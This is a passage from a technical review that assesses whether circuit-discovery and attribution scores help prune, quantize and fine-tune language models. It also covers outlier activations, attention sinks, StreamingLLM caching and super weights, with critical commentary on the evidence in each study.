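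BoolQ contains yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that holds the answer. "Yes" is correct for 62.17% of the questions in the development set, the part commonly used for testing (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *BoolQ*). The intact Llama model scored 75.5%. The table gives the share of that accuracy each pruned model kept, the accuracy this implies, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 11 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The last two rows show what a model would keep by giving the same answer to every question.

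| Score | Type | Accuracy kept | Implied accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | – | 100% | 75.5% | 11 |
| Taylor | gradient | 102.7% | 77.5% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | circuit | 98.6% | 74.4% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | circuit | 92.7% | 70.0% | 56 |
| EAP | circuit | 86.6% | 65.4% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | circuit | 57.1% | 43.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | control | 51.9% | 39.2% | about 340,000 |
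| CD-T | circuit | 50.2% | 37.9% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | weight | 50.1% | 37.8% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | weight and input | 50.1% | 37.8% | about 13,000 |
| Always "yes" | – | 82.3% | 62.2% | – |
| Always "no" | – | 50.1% | 37.8% | – |

IBCircuit kept nearly twice as much accuracy as magnitude, Wanda and random selection, but comparing it with only those three would overstate its advantage. Taylor, the non-circuit score most like the circuit scores, did slightly better than even the best circuit score. Results for the circuit scores ranged from almost no loss of accuracy to complete failure.

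### What the percentages mean on a yes/no test

The retention figures make the weaker methods look better than they are. Magnitude and Wanda both kept 50.1%, which matches the figure for constant "no" answers to one decimal place. Those two pruned models almost certainly answered "no" nearly every time, and the CD-T model was very close to that, so none of the three kept half of the original ability.

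The same correction applies to EAP's 86.6%, because a model that always said "yes" would have kept 82.3%. The intact model beats that strategy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for the IBCircuit model, 7.8 for the EAP-GP model and only 3.2 for the EAP model. The gap between the best circuit scores and ordinary EAP is much wider than it looks in the retention column.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much ability survived, because pruning may shift a model towards one answer without removing all its understanding of the passage. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) recommends also reporting the share of "yes" answers and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%. In the paper's experiments, Qwen3.5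 0.8B answered "no" to 99 of 100 questions after losing 5% of its MLP channels. Qwen2.5 1.5B, after losing 3%, answered "yes" to every question for which it gave a readable answer. Because the correct answer to 70% of the sampled questions was "yes", Qwen2.5 had the higher accuracy, at 53% against 31%, although its balanced accuracy was lower, at 37.9% against 50.7%.

Recovery training can hide the problem. After researchers removed about 1% of the channels from Qwen2.5 and trained it briefly on general text, it scored 71%, but it answered "yes" 97% of the time and its balanced accuracy was 52.6%.

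Balanced accuracy would be especially informative for EAP-IG in the CircuitKIT study. The model pruned with EAP-IG scores had an accuracy of 43.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, yet it had the lowest perplexity of all the pruned models. It may have answered "no" far too often, or it may have lost the ability to use the passage.

Another weakness of the winning methods is their perplexity on ordinary text, which was eight times the intact model's for Taylor and fourteen times for IBCircuit. Neither method produced a useful compressed general-purpose model, even though both models still answered BoolQ questions well. Among the five best methods, those that kept the most accuracy tended to have the worst perplexity, so an engineer choosing among them by perplexity would have picked EAP-IG.

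### Faithful circuits that prune badly

Seth and colleagues also measured the patch faithfulness of the components that each score selected. Across ten scores, higher patch faithfulness was associated with lower retention (rank correlation −0.78). CD-T, Wanda and magnitude selected components that were faithful by this measure, but the models built from them collapsed. IBCircuit's selection was both faithful and effective.

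A likely explanation is that patching leaves components like B in the small example running outside the circuit, whereas pruning switches them off. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) had already argued for judging a circuit by pruning away the rest of the model. Circuits from earlier patching-based methods performed the task poorly under that stricter test.

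This can explain why patch faithfulness fails to predict retention, but it does not fully explain why the two are strongly negatively correlated. The EAP-IG result is puzzling because *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced the method, found that its circuits were more faithful than those of EAP, yet EAP kept far more accuracy than EAP-IG in the pruning study.

The figure of −0.78 also rests on little evidence. At least four of the ten scores produced models at or near the constant-"no" level, so their order relative to one another is almost uninformative. The three EAP methods are variants of one another, so they are not fully independent cases, and the results come from a single seed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that even exact measurements of a component's effect vary widely from prompt to prompt, and that gradient approximations add error.

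The pruning runs come from a larger audit by Seth and co-authors, *Faithfulness is not actionability* (2026), which covers two models and two tasks. The toolkit paper gives the full pruning table only for Llama on BoolQ. It reports that the findings hold qualitatively for a Gemma model and a second task, but that the correlation between patch faithfulness and retention changes sign between tasks. The evidence suggests that high patch faithfulness does not make a circuit safe to prune with, but it does not support preferring unfaithful circuits.

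*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reached a compatible result with a more tightly controlled comparison. It ran each search method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run, and compared only circuits of the same size from the same method. The more faithful circuit in a pair sometimes performed worse on new examples. In such pairs from one method, with the rest of the model set to zero, the more faithful circuit scored an average of 11.75 percentage points lower. That average excludes pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly, so it doesn't show how often misranking happens.

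### How strong were the baselines?

Wanda's collapse in the CircuitKIT study is weak evidence of how it performs in normal use. Its designers meant it for single weights, which is how von Rad and colleagues tested it. Ranking whole heads and MLP blocks requires comparisons that the original method does not make. Song, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *StructPrune*, warn that removing whole units tends to do severe damage when each layer is pruned independently, though they also use a version of Wanda adapted to whole units.

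Weight magnitude is a weak baseline for removing whole components, so beating it is little evidence in favor of a circuit score. *Large Models for Small Devices* used magnitude to remove about 1% of the MLP channels from three small models, and the models' scores on a reading test fell by 18 to 65 points. Taylor is a stronger baseline, and no circuit score in the CircuitKIT table beat it.

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, compared a causal score with Wanda on Wanda's own ground, the removal of single weights. Their method switches off one head at a time and measures how much the loss rises on a few hundred reasoning problems. It converts the result into a factor between 1 and 10 and scores each weight in the head as

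score = |w| × factor for the head

MLP weights receive the average factor of the heads in the same layer. The method removes heads one at a time, so it needs no first-order estimate, but it can miss pairs of heads that compensate for each other's removal.

With the same calibration data and 10% of the weights removed from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the causal method scored 71.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, while Wanda scored 59.5%. With 20% removed, Wanda led by 72.1% to 65.4%. Wanda's model did 12.6 points better after losing twice as many weights, which suggests that chance or some detail of the scoring can shift these results by more than many of the differences between methods. The causal method's largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, a science test, where it scored 70.8% and Wanda 43.9% with 20% removed. Sheth and colleagues used Wanda as their only pruning baseline. They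 did not include a Taylor score or a control that assigns the same factors to heads at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing which heads matter.

### Which tokens to score

A causal score also depends on which part of the model's response is used to measure it. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Mishra scored each head by replacing its output with its average output and measuring how much the loss rose, either on the reasoning tokens or on the final answer alone.

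The final answer is a poor target for scoring heads, because a model has usually stated it already in its reasoning and only has to copy it, a step that removing a head hardly affects. In the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, a single head out of hundreds accounted for at least 96% of the total importance, so the ranking of the other heads was nearly arbitrary.

Mishra then used both versions of the score to prune two models with 1.5 billion weights and 336 heads each. Mishra removed 40 heads from one and 44 from the other, so that pruning by reasoning tokens would leave about half the original GSM8K accuracy. Pruning by the final answer lowered accuracy by a further 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points, and it did worse in all five seeds of both models. At 7 billion weights, with three seeds, the results varied too much to show which version was better. Perplexity was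 again misleading, because in both larger models it was better after pruning by the final answer.

These results show how much a better choice of tokens can improve a causal score, but a Taylor score could use the same tokens. The only plain baseline was pruning by weight size, which left one of the smaller models with about 1% accuracy. Even with the better causal score, removing 12% to 13% of the heads halved the smaller models' accuracy at mathematics, whereas CircuitKIT removed 30% of the heads and MLP blocks with almost no loss on BoolQ. BoolQ demands much less of a model because it needs a one-word answer rather than a chain of correct steps.

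Mishra also tested whether to protect the components that matter specifically for reasoning. Once Mishra separated importance for reasoning from general importance, the remaining signal was no stronger than noise. At every budget tested, protecting the components this signal picked out worked worse than protecting those whose removal did the most damage overall.

Finer-grained scores were no better. In one of the 1.5-billion-weight models, the effects of single MLP neurons were too small to measure reliably, and the neuron rankings from two halves of the calibration data were almost independent. Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. In 90% of these groups, the effect of removing the whole group had the opposite sign to the sum of its members' separate effects. Part of that mismatch may be numerical error, since the separate effects were so small. It is still a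 reason for caution about any method that scores a group by summing its members' scores, as both Taylor and attribution patching do.

### What engineers use in practice

Working compression recipes often rely on even simpler scores and then train the damaged model. Minitron, a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, removes layers, heads, MLP neurons and dimensions of the token vectors. To score an MLP neuron position j, it runs the model on a calibration set and computes

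importance = Σ over layers (average |activation of neuron j|)²

It scores the dimensions of the token vectors in the same way, and it scores whole layers by how much they change their input. These scores require only forward passes, with no gradients or contrasting prompts.

Kinas and colleagues applied this approach to Bielik-11B, a Polish language model. They reduced the model from 11.04 to 7.35 billion weights by removing whole layers and MLP neurons. They then trained the smaller model with logit distillation from the original, followed by instruction fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The finished model recovered about 90% of the original's performance and ran up to 50% faster.

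That result does not prove that activation size picks the best components, because training after pruning repaired much of the damage and may have evened out differences between scores. But for an engineer who plans to distil anyway, a circuit score is useful only if it leads to a better model after distillation, and the CircuitKIT comparison stops before that stage. According to Kinas and colleagues, Minitron needs less than 3% of the data used for the original training, so the repair takes much less compute than training a new model.

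Speed and file size depend on more than which components are removed. When *Large Models for Small Devices* pruned MLP channels and then quantized the models to about 4 bits, the files grew by 21% to 49%. The file format stores weights in blocks of 256, so matrices whose new widths didn't fit the blocks had to stay at a higher precision. In every controlled comparison on an ordinary processor, the pruned model ran more slowly than the original.

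## Choosing which weights to keep precise or to retrain

Unlike pruning, quantization and fine-tuning keep every component. The engineer decides only which weights get more bits or more training, so a mistake should do less harm than removing the wrong component. Knowing which weights matter could still improve the choice.

### Mixed precision

The simplest kind of quantization divides the range of each row of a weight matrix into equal steps:

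step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᴺ − 1)

N is the number of bits. With 2 bits, a row whose weights run from −0.2 to 0.4 has a step of 0.2, so every weight must become −0.2, 0, 0.2 or 0.4. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0, and 0.15 becomes 0.2.

*ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) notes that 4 bits per weight are often enough but that accuracy falls rapidly below that. Most weights tolerate coarse rounding, but errors in a few can ruin the model. Mixed-precision methods therefore store most weights with 2 or 3 bits and a small share with 16. Each 16-bit weight takes up about 32 bits, because the file must also record its position. If 0.35% of the weights stay at 16 bits and the rest get 2, the average is 0.9965 × 2 + 0.0035 × 32, or about 2.1 bits per weight.

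### Task-Circuit Quantization

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, use ideas from circuit discovery to choose the protected share. Their method, TACQ, tries to protect the weights that matter most for one task:

1. TACQ quantizes the whole model once as a trial and records the new value of every weight.
2. It runs the original model on calibration examples from the task and computes the gradient of the loss for every weight.
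3. It scores each weight as |w| × |∂L/∂w| × |w after the trial − w|, averaged over the examples.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring weights, about 0.35% of the total, at 16 bits. It quantizes the rest with GPTQ, a standard method that rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error.

TACQ multiplies a weight's gradient by the change in the weight, an approach taken from edge attribution patching. That method compares an activation on two prompts, while TACQ compares a weight before and after rounding. The product estimates how much the rounding will change the loss, but it is zero for any weight that already equals a permitted value, even if the gradient there is large. The trial rounding only approximates the final rounding, so Xiao and colleagues add the size of the weight as a safeguard. Weight size times gradient is the Taylor score from pruning,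 applied to a single weight.

The calibration sample had about 262,000 tokens, the usual amount for GPTQ. That came to 318 examples for GSM8K and 360 for MMLU, separate from the test questions. The competing methods received the same task data. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | GSM8K, 2 bits | MMLU, 2 bits | GSM8K, 3 bits | MMLU, 3 bits |
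|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not quantized | 73.5 | 66.5 | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| GPTQ | 2.9 | 26.8 | 52.0 | 56.3 |
| SqueezeLLM | 2.1 | 26.3 | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| SPQR | 1.2 | 25.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| SliM-LLM | 20.1 | 34.8 | 66.2 | 62.0 |
| TACQ | 36.1 | 49.2 | 67.1 | 63.3 |

At 2 bits, TACQ far outperformed the other methods. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, it scored 21.9%, while no competitor scored above 0.2%. It also led on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 72.5% on MMLU with TACQ and 62.5% with SliM-LLM. At 3 bits, the lead over SliM-LLM shrank to one or two points, and on GSM8K it was smaller than the variation between runs. SPQR scored so poorly at 2 bits partly because of its settings, which meant storing most weights with a single bit to fit the budget. Xiao and colleagues expect that other settings would improve its results.

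### How much of the gain comes from interpretability

Xiao and colleagues also varied the score alone, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. These are the MMLU results, with plain GPTQ added as the case in which no weight stays at 16 bits:

| Score used to choose the 16-bit weights | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| No weights chosen | 26.8 | 56.3 |
| Weight size | 33.0 | 59.8 |
| Gradient | 42.7 | 62.1 |
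| Weight size × gradient (Taylor) | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| Gradient × change from rounding | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| All three (TACQ) | 49.2 | 63.9 |

At 2 bits, TACQ gains 22.4 points over plain GPTQ, and the Taylor score alone achieves 21.1 of them. The term borrowed from attribution patching adds the other 1.3. Adding that term to the gradient alone improves the result by 5 points, but so does adding weight size instead. At 3 bits, the full score leads the Taylor score by 0.6 points, about the same as the difference between two results the paper reports for TACQ (63.3% and 63.9%).

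Even the borrowed term, the gradient multiplied by the rounding error, had already been used outside interpretability. *Beyond Outliers* (2026) describes LLM-MQ, a 2023 quantization method that uses this product to decide how many bits each layer gets. Xiao and colleagues apply it to single weights. They define a circuit as a set of weights associated with performance on the task, which does not require the weights to work together. Their comparison also doesn't test weights chosen at random, though a random choice would have to beat choosing by weight size by a wide margin to change the conclusion.

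Task data made as much difference as the score used to choose weights. At 2 bits, TACQ scored 48.0% on the humanities part of MMLU when calibrated on questions from that part, and 31.2% when calibrated on general text from Wikipedia. The same change of data lowered SliM-LLM's result from 35.3% to 24.0%, which is no better than guessing. Plain GPTQ, which protects no weights, scored 52.0% on GSM8K at 3 bits after calibration on GSM8K and 17.5% after calibration on general text. At 4 bits the difference was only 2.4 points. An engineer who needs a 2- or 3-bit model for one task should therefore calibrate on that task and use a gradient score. Circuit discovery inspired TACQ's score, but an engineer could have reached nearly the same result without it.

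### CircuitKIT's quantization study

The CircuitKIT toolkit allows a comparison with scores from actual circuit searches. Seth and colleagues used nine scores to decide which components should keep higher precision, testing 45 combinations across two models. Every run left 5% of the model in floating point and otherwise used 3-bit weights and 8-bit activations. They averaged the results for each score, then compared the retained accuracy with the faithfulness of the components that score had selected.

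Patch faithfulness did not predict retained accuracy (rank correlation +0.23, p = 0.55), but ablation faithfulness did (+0.73, p = 0.031). On whether circuits helped, Seth and colleagues say only that choosing components by circuit score did not do significantly worse than uniform precision, which gives an engineer no reason to run a circuit search before quantizing.

They offer two explanations, which do not fit together well. The first is that quantization never discards a component completely, so errors in the ranking can't do much harm. If that were the only reason, ablation faithfulness should not predict anything either. The second is that a score helps when the damage it simulates resembles the damage the intervention does. They consider ablation, which here sets outputs to zero, closer to rounding error than patching is.

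Nine points are too few to establish that ablation faithfulness is the better predictor. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.73 and −0.5 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.23, and these overlap heavily. Correcting for having tried two scores would raise the p-value from 0.031 to 0.062. Some of the scores are also variants of one another, as in the pruning study. Pruning would test the idea more directly because it actually sets components to zero, but for pruning Seth and colleagues report only how patch faithfulness relates to retained accuracy.

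### Does the simulated damage have to match?

Compression research provides better evidence for the idea. Li and colleagues quantized a model to 3 bits, restored one layer at a time to 16 bits, and measured how much the loss changed. They tried to predict these changes from gradients. Gradients from the quantized model ranked the layers correctly but overestimated the size of the effects, while gradients from the original model did not rank the layers meaningfully. This held for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

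The reason is that gradient estimates hold only for small changes, and a model with 3-bit weights is far from the original. Training has also left the original near a minimum of the loss, where gradients are close to zero. When Li and colleagues kept 1% of individual weights at 16 bits, gradients from the quantized model again gave consistently better results. TACQ takes its gradients from the original model, so using the quantized model's gradients might be a simple way to improve it.

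In TACQ's comparison of scores, the Taylor score, which simulates deleting a weight, did as well as the score that simulates rounding it. Deleting and rounding do similar damage at 2 bits, so this result doesn't count against the idea. Zero is always one of the permitted values, and Xiao and colleagues point out that most weights are close to zero, so rounding to 2 bits deletes many of them, like the weight of 0.05 in the example above. This similarity also makes it more plausible that ablation resembles 3-bit quantization, at least for small weights.

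An engineer can avoid relying on a stand-in for quantization error by quantizing a small part of the model and measuring the effect. *MXSens* (2026) quantizes one layer at a time and measures the error in the model's final output. *You Had One Job* (LeVi, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) approximates this with less compute. It adds noise about as large as a 4-bit rounding step to one layer's activations and measures how much the next-token probabilities change on prompts from the task. The layers with the largest effect get 8 bits and the others get 4. In most of the paper's tests, this method and a related score based on activation statistics beat methods that ignore the task, and neither requires locating a circuit.

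### Retraining part of a model

Similarly, fine-tuning only some of the weights may teach a model a task while leaving the rest of it intact. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 BoolQ questions in three ways, updating the 30% of components with the highest scores, a random 30%, or the whole model. They used the same data and settings each time. Before training, the model's accuracy was 41.3% under this study's test procedure, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.05.

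| Score | Accuracy: top 30% | Random 30% | Everything | Perplexity: top 30% | Random 30% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |
| Taylor | 69.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 11.6 | 13.9 | 20.6 |

IBCircuit beat its random control by 3 points, or nine of the 300 test questions. Averaged over all 16 combinations of score and model, random selection did better than scored selection by 0.1 percentage points. The test may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest benefit, since a model that always answers "yes" gets about 62% on BoolQ and every result in the table is within eight points of that.

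Partial and full training differ much more clearly in perplexity, which rose to between 12.0 and 14.1 with circuit scores, between 11.7 and 13.9 with random selection, and between 14.2 and 22.0 with full training. Seth and colleagues conclude that freezing 70% of the model limits how far it can drift, regardless of which 70% is frozen. All three methods used the same learning rate, so full training at a lower rate might also have raised perplexity less.

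### Circuit-aware LoRA

One study does report a gain from circuits over a random choice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, worked with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune cheaply. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

new W = W + BA

The rank is the number of columns in B, and a higher rank means more trainable weights. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model and used EAP-IG to find its circuit before and after fine-tuning. For each layer, they added up the changes in the scores of the circuit's connections, and they selected the five layers with the largest totals. Their method, CircuitLoRA, gives those layers a higher rank. The control gives the higher rank to five random layers. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic tasks, averaged over five seeds, for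 Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers.

| Method | Trainable weights | Addition and subtraction up to 300 | Multiplication and division | Number sequences | Least common multiple | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5 | 96.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| Random layers, ranks 32 and 8 | 0.72% | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
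| CircuitLoRA, ranks 32 and 8 | 0.72% | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |

CircuitLoRA beat the random control by an average of 4.0 points on these five tasks, and also beat it on four other ranges of addition and subtraction. It roughly matched ordinary rank-32 LoRA with less than half as many trainable weights. This evidence is stronger than CircuitKIT's single-seed result, and it includes the matched random control that TACQ lacks.

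The learning rates weaken the comparison with random layers, however. Wang and colleagues set a separate rate for the selected layers on each task, but they list no rates for the random control. On number sequences, where the gain over random layers was largest at 10.5 points, the selected layers trained at twice the rate of the others. If the random layers' rate was not set in the same way, part of the gain comes from tuning. Wang and colleagues also used the same held-out fifth of the data to find the circuits and to measure accuracy. Choosing five of 24 layers leaves little room for overfitting, but the random layers were chosen without that data.

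A second version, with ranks of 64 and 32, scored even higher, but its reported size cannot be right. The paper lists 1.42% trainable weights for this version and 1.75% for a uniform rank of 32, although ranks of 64 and 32 need more trainable weights than a uniform 32. The 1.42% figure fits ranks of 64 and 16.

CircuitLoRA also uses more compute than the methods it is compared with, because it needs a complete fine-tuning run and two circuit searches before its own training begins. After that fine-tuning run, an engineer could instead measure how far each layer's weights moved, but Wang and colleagues do not test this simpler alternative. Their accuracy tables also omit AdaLoRA, which adjusts ranks during training.

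The earlier training run that CircuitLoRA needs may also explain why it beat random selection when CircuitKIT's scores did not. CircuitKIT's circuits show what the model relies on before it learns the task, while CircuitLoRA uses a record of where training changed the model. If the model does badly at the task at first, that record seems more relevant to choosing which parts to train.

Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for two-step problems, such as (43 − 7) × 21, by combining the circuits for the separate operations instead of finding a new one. This version scored 65.5%, compared with 67.2% for the purpose-made circuit and 62.3% for random layers. *IFCLoRA* (2026) notes that extracting a full circuit often takes a lot of computation. It sets the ranks before any fine-tuning, using a graph of interactions inside the model.

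## Extreme activations and attention sinks: a finding that changed quantization and caching

Circuit scores added little to gradients for choosing which weights to keep at high precision. Another line of quantization research began when 8-bit arithmetic, which worked for small language models, failed for large ones. Researchers traced the failure to a few extremely large activations. They later worked out what many of these activations are for, and these findings changed how engineers store models, run them on very long texts and design attention.

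### How one large value spoils a scale

To run a model's matrix multiplications on 8-bit integers, an engineer has to round the activations as well as the weights. The most common method, absmax quantization, fits the integers from −127 to 127 to the largest value present:

stored integer = round(127 × value / largest absolute value)

If all the values lie between −1 and 1, they can use 255 levels, spaced 0.008 apart. If one value is 60, the step grows to 60/127, or about 0.47, which leaves only five levels between −1 and 1: −0.94, −0.47, 0, 0.47 and 0.94. Any value smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude becomes zero.

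Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, showed that this happens in real models. They searched for outlier features, hidden-state dimensions where activations reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 such values, all in six dimensions. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and ordinary 8-bit quantization began to fail at the same size. The model depended on these dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, whereas setting seven random dimensions to zero raised it by 0.1%.

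Giving each token its own scale does not solve the problem, because the same dimensions are large for most tokens. LLM.int8() therefore multiplies the outlier dimensions at 16 bits and the rest, more than 99.9% of the values, at 8 bits, then adds the results. On a model with 13 billion weights, perplexity was 12.45 before quantization, 19.08 with one scale per matrix, 16.48 with a scale for every row and column, and 12.45 with LLM.int8(). The method cut the memory needed for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, by a factor of 1.96. The extra steps can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion weights.

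To build this method, Dettmers and colleagues had to know where the outliers were and that the model depended on them. They located the outliers with simple statistics and established the dependence with an ablation, without any theory of what the outliers do. Kinas and colleagues note that the same observation about outliers motivated Wanda's pruning score.

### Heads with nothing to do

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, proposed a reason why models develop outliers. It starts from softmax, the function that turns a head's scores for the tokens into attention weights:

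weight of token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

1. A head often has nothing useful to add to a token. Its best output would be zero, but softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so the head has to take its output from somewhere.
2. The head learns to put almost all its attention on a token with little meaning, such as a full stop, and to read a vector close to zero from it. The output is then close to zero as well. Such a token is an attention sink.
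3. To attract that much attention, the sink needs a far higher score than the other tokens. If 99 other tokens have equal scores, leaving them 1% of the attention in total takes a gap of about 9.2, and leaving them 0.1% takes 11.5. Leaving them nothing would take an infinite gap.
4. Normalization rescales the vectors inside each layer, which shrinks large values. An earlier MLP therefore has to write an enormous value into the sink's vector for the gap to survive.
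5. Since softmax never reaches exactly zero, training keeps pushing the gap, and with it the outlier, upwards.

In BERT, an early language model, more than 97% of the outliers in the layers studied occurred at full stops, commas and the special token that separates sentences. An attention head associated with the most common outlier dimension gave these tokens most of its attention but took only small vectors from them.

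Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied the largest activations in newer models. In LLaMA2-7B, a hidden state for a short text contained about 40,000 activations, of which at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The massive activations always appeared in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

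Setting these four activations to zero in one layer made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of medium-sized activations to zero did no harm. When Sun and colleagues instead fixed the massive activations at their average values, accuracy was 68.94%. The values therefore carry almost no information about the text, yet the model cannot work without them. They act as a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input. The tokens that hold them attract most of the attention in later layers and add nearly the same vector to every other token. In Bondarenko and colleagues' account, the sink instead adds almost nothing, but in both accounts the head's output hardly depends on the text.

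The explanation may not cover the outliers that made 8-bit quantization fail in 2022. An outlier feature is large at many tokens, while a massive activation occurs at very few. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none shared a dimension with the massive activations. Bondarenko and colleagues had treated the outliers in earlier studies as one phenomenon, but their examples, at full stops and separators, look more like massive activations.

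Later research also separated sinks from massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that rearranging normalization can suppress massive activations while leaving sinks in place. It attributes sinks mainly to the size of the space in which heads compare tokens and to the lengths of the training texts. It also gives sinks a more active role in making some heads concentrate on nearby words. Massive activations seem to be the usual way transformers create sinks, but not the only one.

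### Keeping the first tokens in the cache

When a model writes text, each attention head needs a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. The key determines how much attention the token gets, and the value is what the head reads from it. The model caches both to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, so the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens.

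Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that caching only the most recent tokens fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it cached the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it cached the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent. The first token is usually the sink because every later token can attend to it. If a sink that holds 90% of a head's attention is removed, softmax makes every remaining weight ten times as large, and a head that should add almost nothing adds a great deal.

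To test whether the first tokens mattered because of their content, Xiao, Tian and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, so position mattered much more than content.

StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones in the cache. It ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens and was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as recomputing the window at every step, the only alternative with acceptable quality. In a test that fed science questions to Llama-2-7B-Chat in one continuous stream, the model answered 71.3% correctly with StreamingLLM, the same as when it received the questions one at a time, and 3.6% with only recent tokens in the cache. Unlike caches that keep the whole text for a few retrieval heads, StreamingLLM discards everything between the first tokens and the window, so the model cannot use it. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Hugging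 Face's Transformers library and other software for running models have adopted the method.

An engineer could have discovered the trick by trial and error, since perplexity jumps when the first tokens drop out. But the explanation also made it possible to predict that a model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text should need only that token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues confirmed this with small models of 160 million weights. The model with the sink token reached a perplexity of 18.01 when it kept that token alone. The ordinary model reached 18.49 with one first token and 18.05 with two, so the gain over keeping a second token was small.

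### Weights that a model cannot lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the largest activations back to individual weights. An MLP's output in dimension j is a sum of products, and for a massive activation one product makes up nearly all of it:

yⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ ≈ wⱼₘxₘ

The weight wⱼₘ is a super weight. A single run on any prompt is enough to find it, because the spike in the MLP's output gives its row and the spike in the input gives its column. Apple's *The Super Weight* lists the positions for common models. It places Llama-2-7B's super weight in row 2533, one of the two dimensions where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations.

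Removing one super weight can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, including larger ones, does little harm, according to Apple. The reason for the collapse is only partly clear. Graphcore Research's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary of Apple's paper, notes that restoring the massive activation after removing the weight recovers only some of the lost performance. Without the super weight, the model also becomes much more likely to produce words such as "the", and nobody has fully explained why.

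This knowledge was still useful for compression. Yu and colleagues capped the other large weights, which narrows the range the integers must cover. They then rounded all the weights and restored the super weight at full precision. This let one scale serve a much larger block of weights, which saves space. For activations, keeping only the super weight's output precise made simple rounding competitive with more elaborate methods. Apple notes that earlier research had put the share of vital outlier weights as low as 0.01%, but that still means protecting hundreds of thousands of weights in a model with billions.

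Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal test in five models at the positions published by Yu and colleagues, and all five collapsed. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In five other models, removing the two largest weights of the relevant MLP matrices had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but they searched those models by weight size rather than by activation spikes, so the result mainly shows that size is a poor way to find super weights.

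They also tried training only the most important weights. On a four-option science test, OLMo-1B scored 60.7% before training and about 26% after training on 4,096 selected weights, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised the score to 64.2%, though with only one seed. A weight that a model cannot lose may therefore be a bad one to change. However, Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so nearly all the selected weights must have been merely large, and the experiment is better evidence about large weights in general than about super weights.

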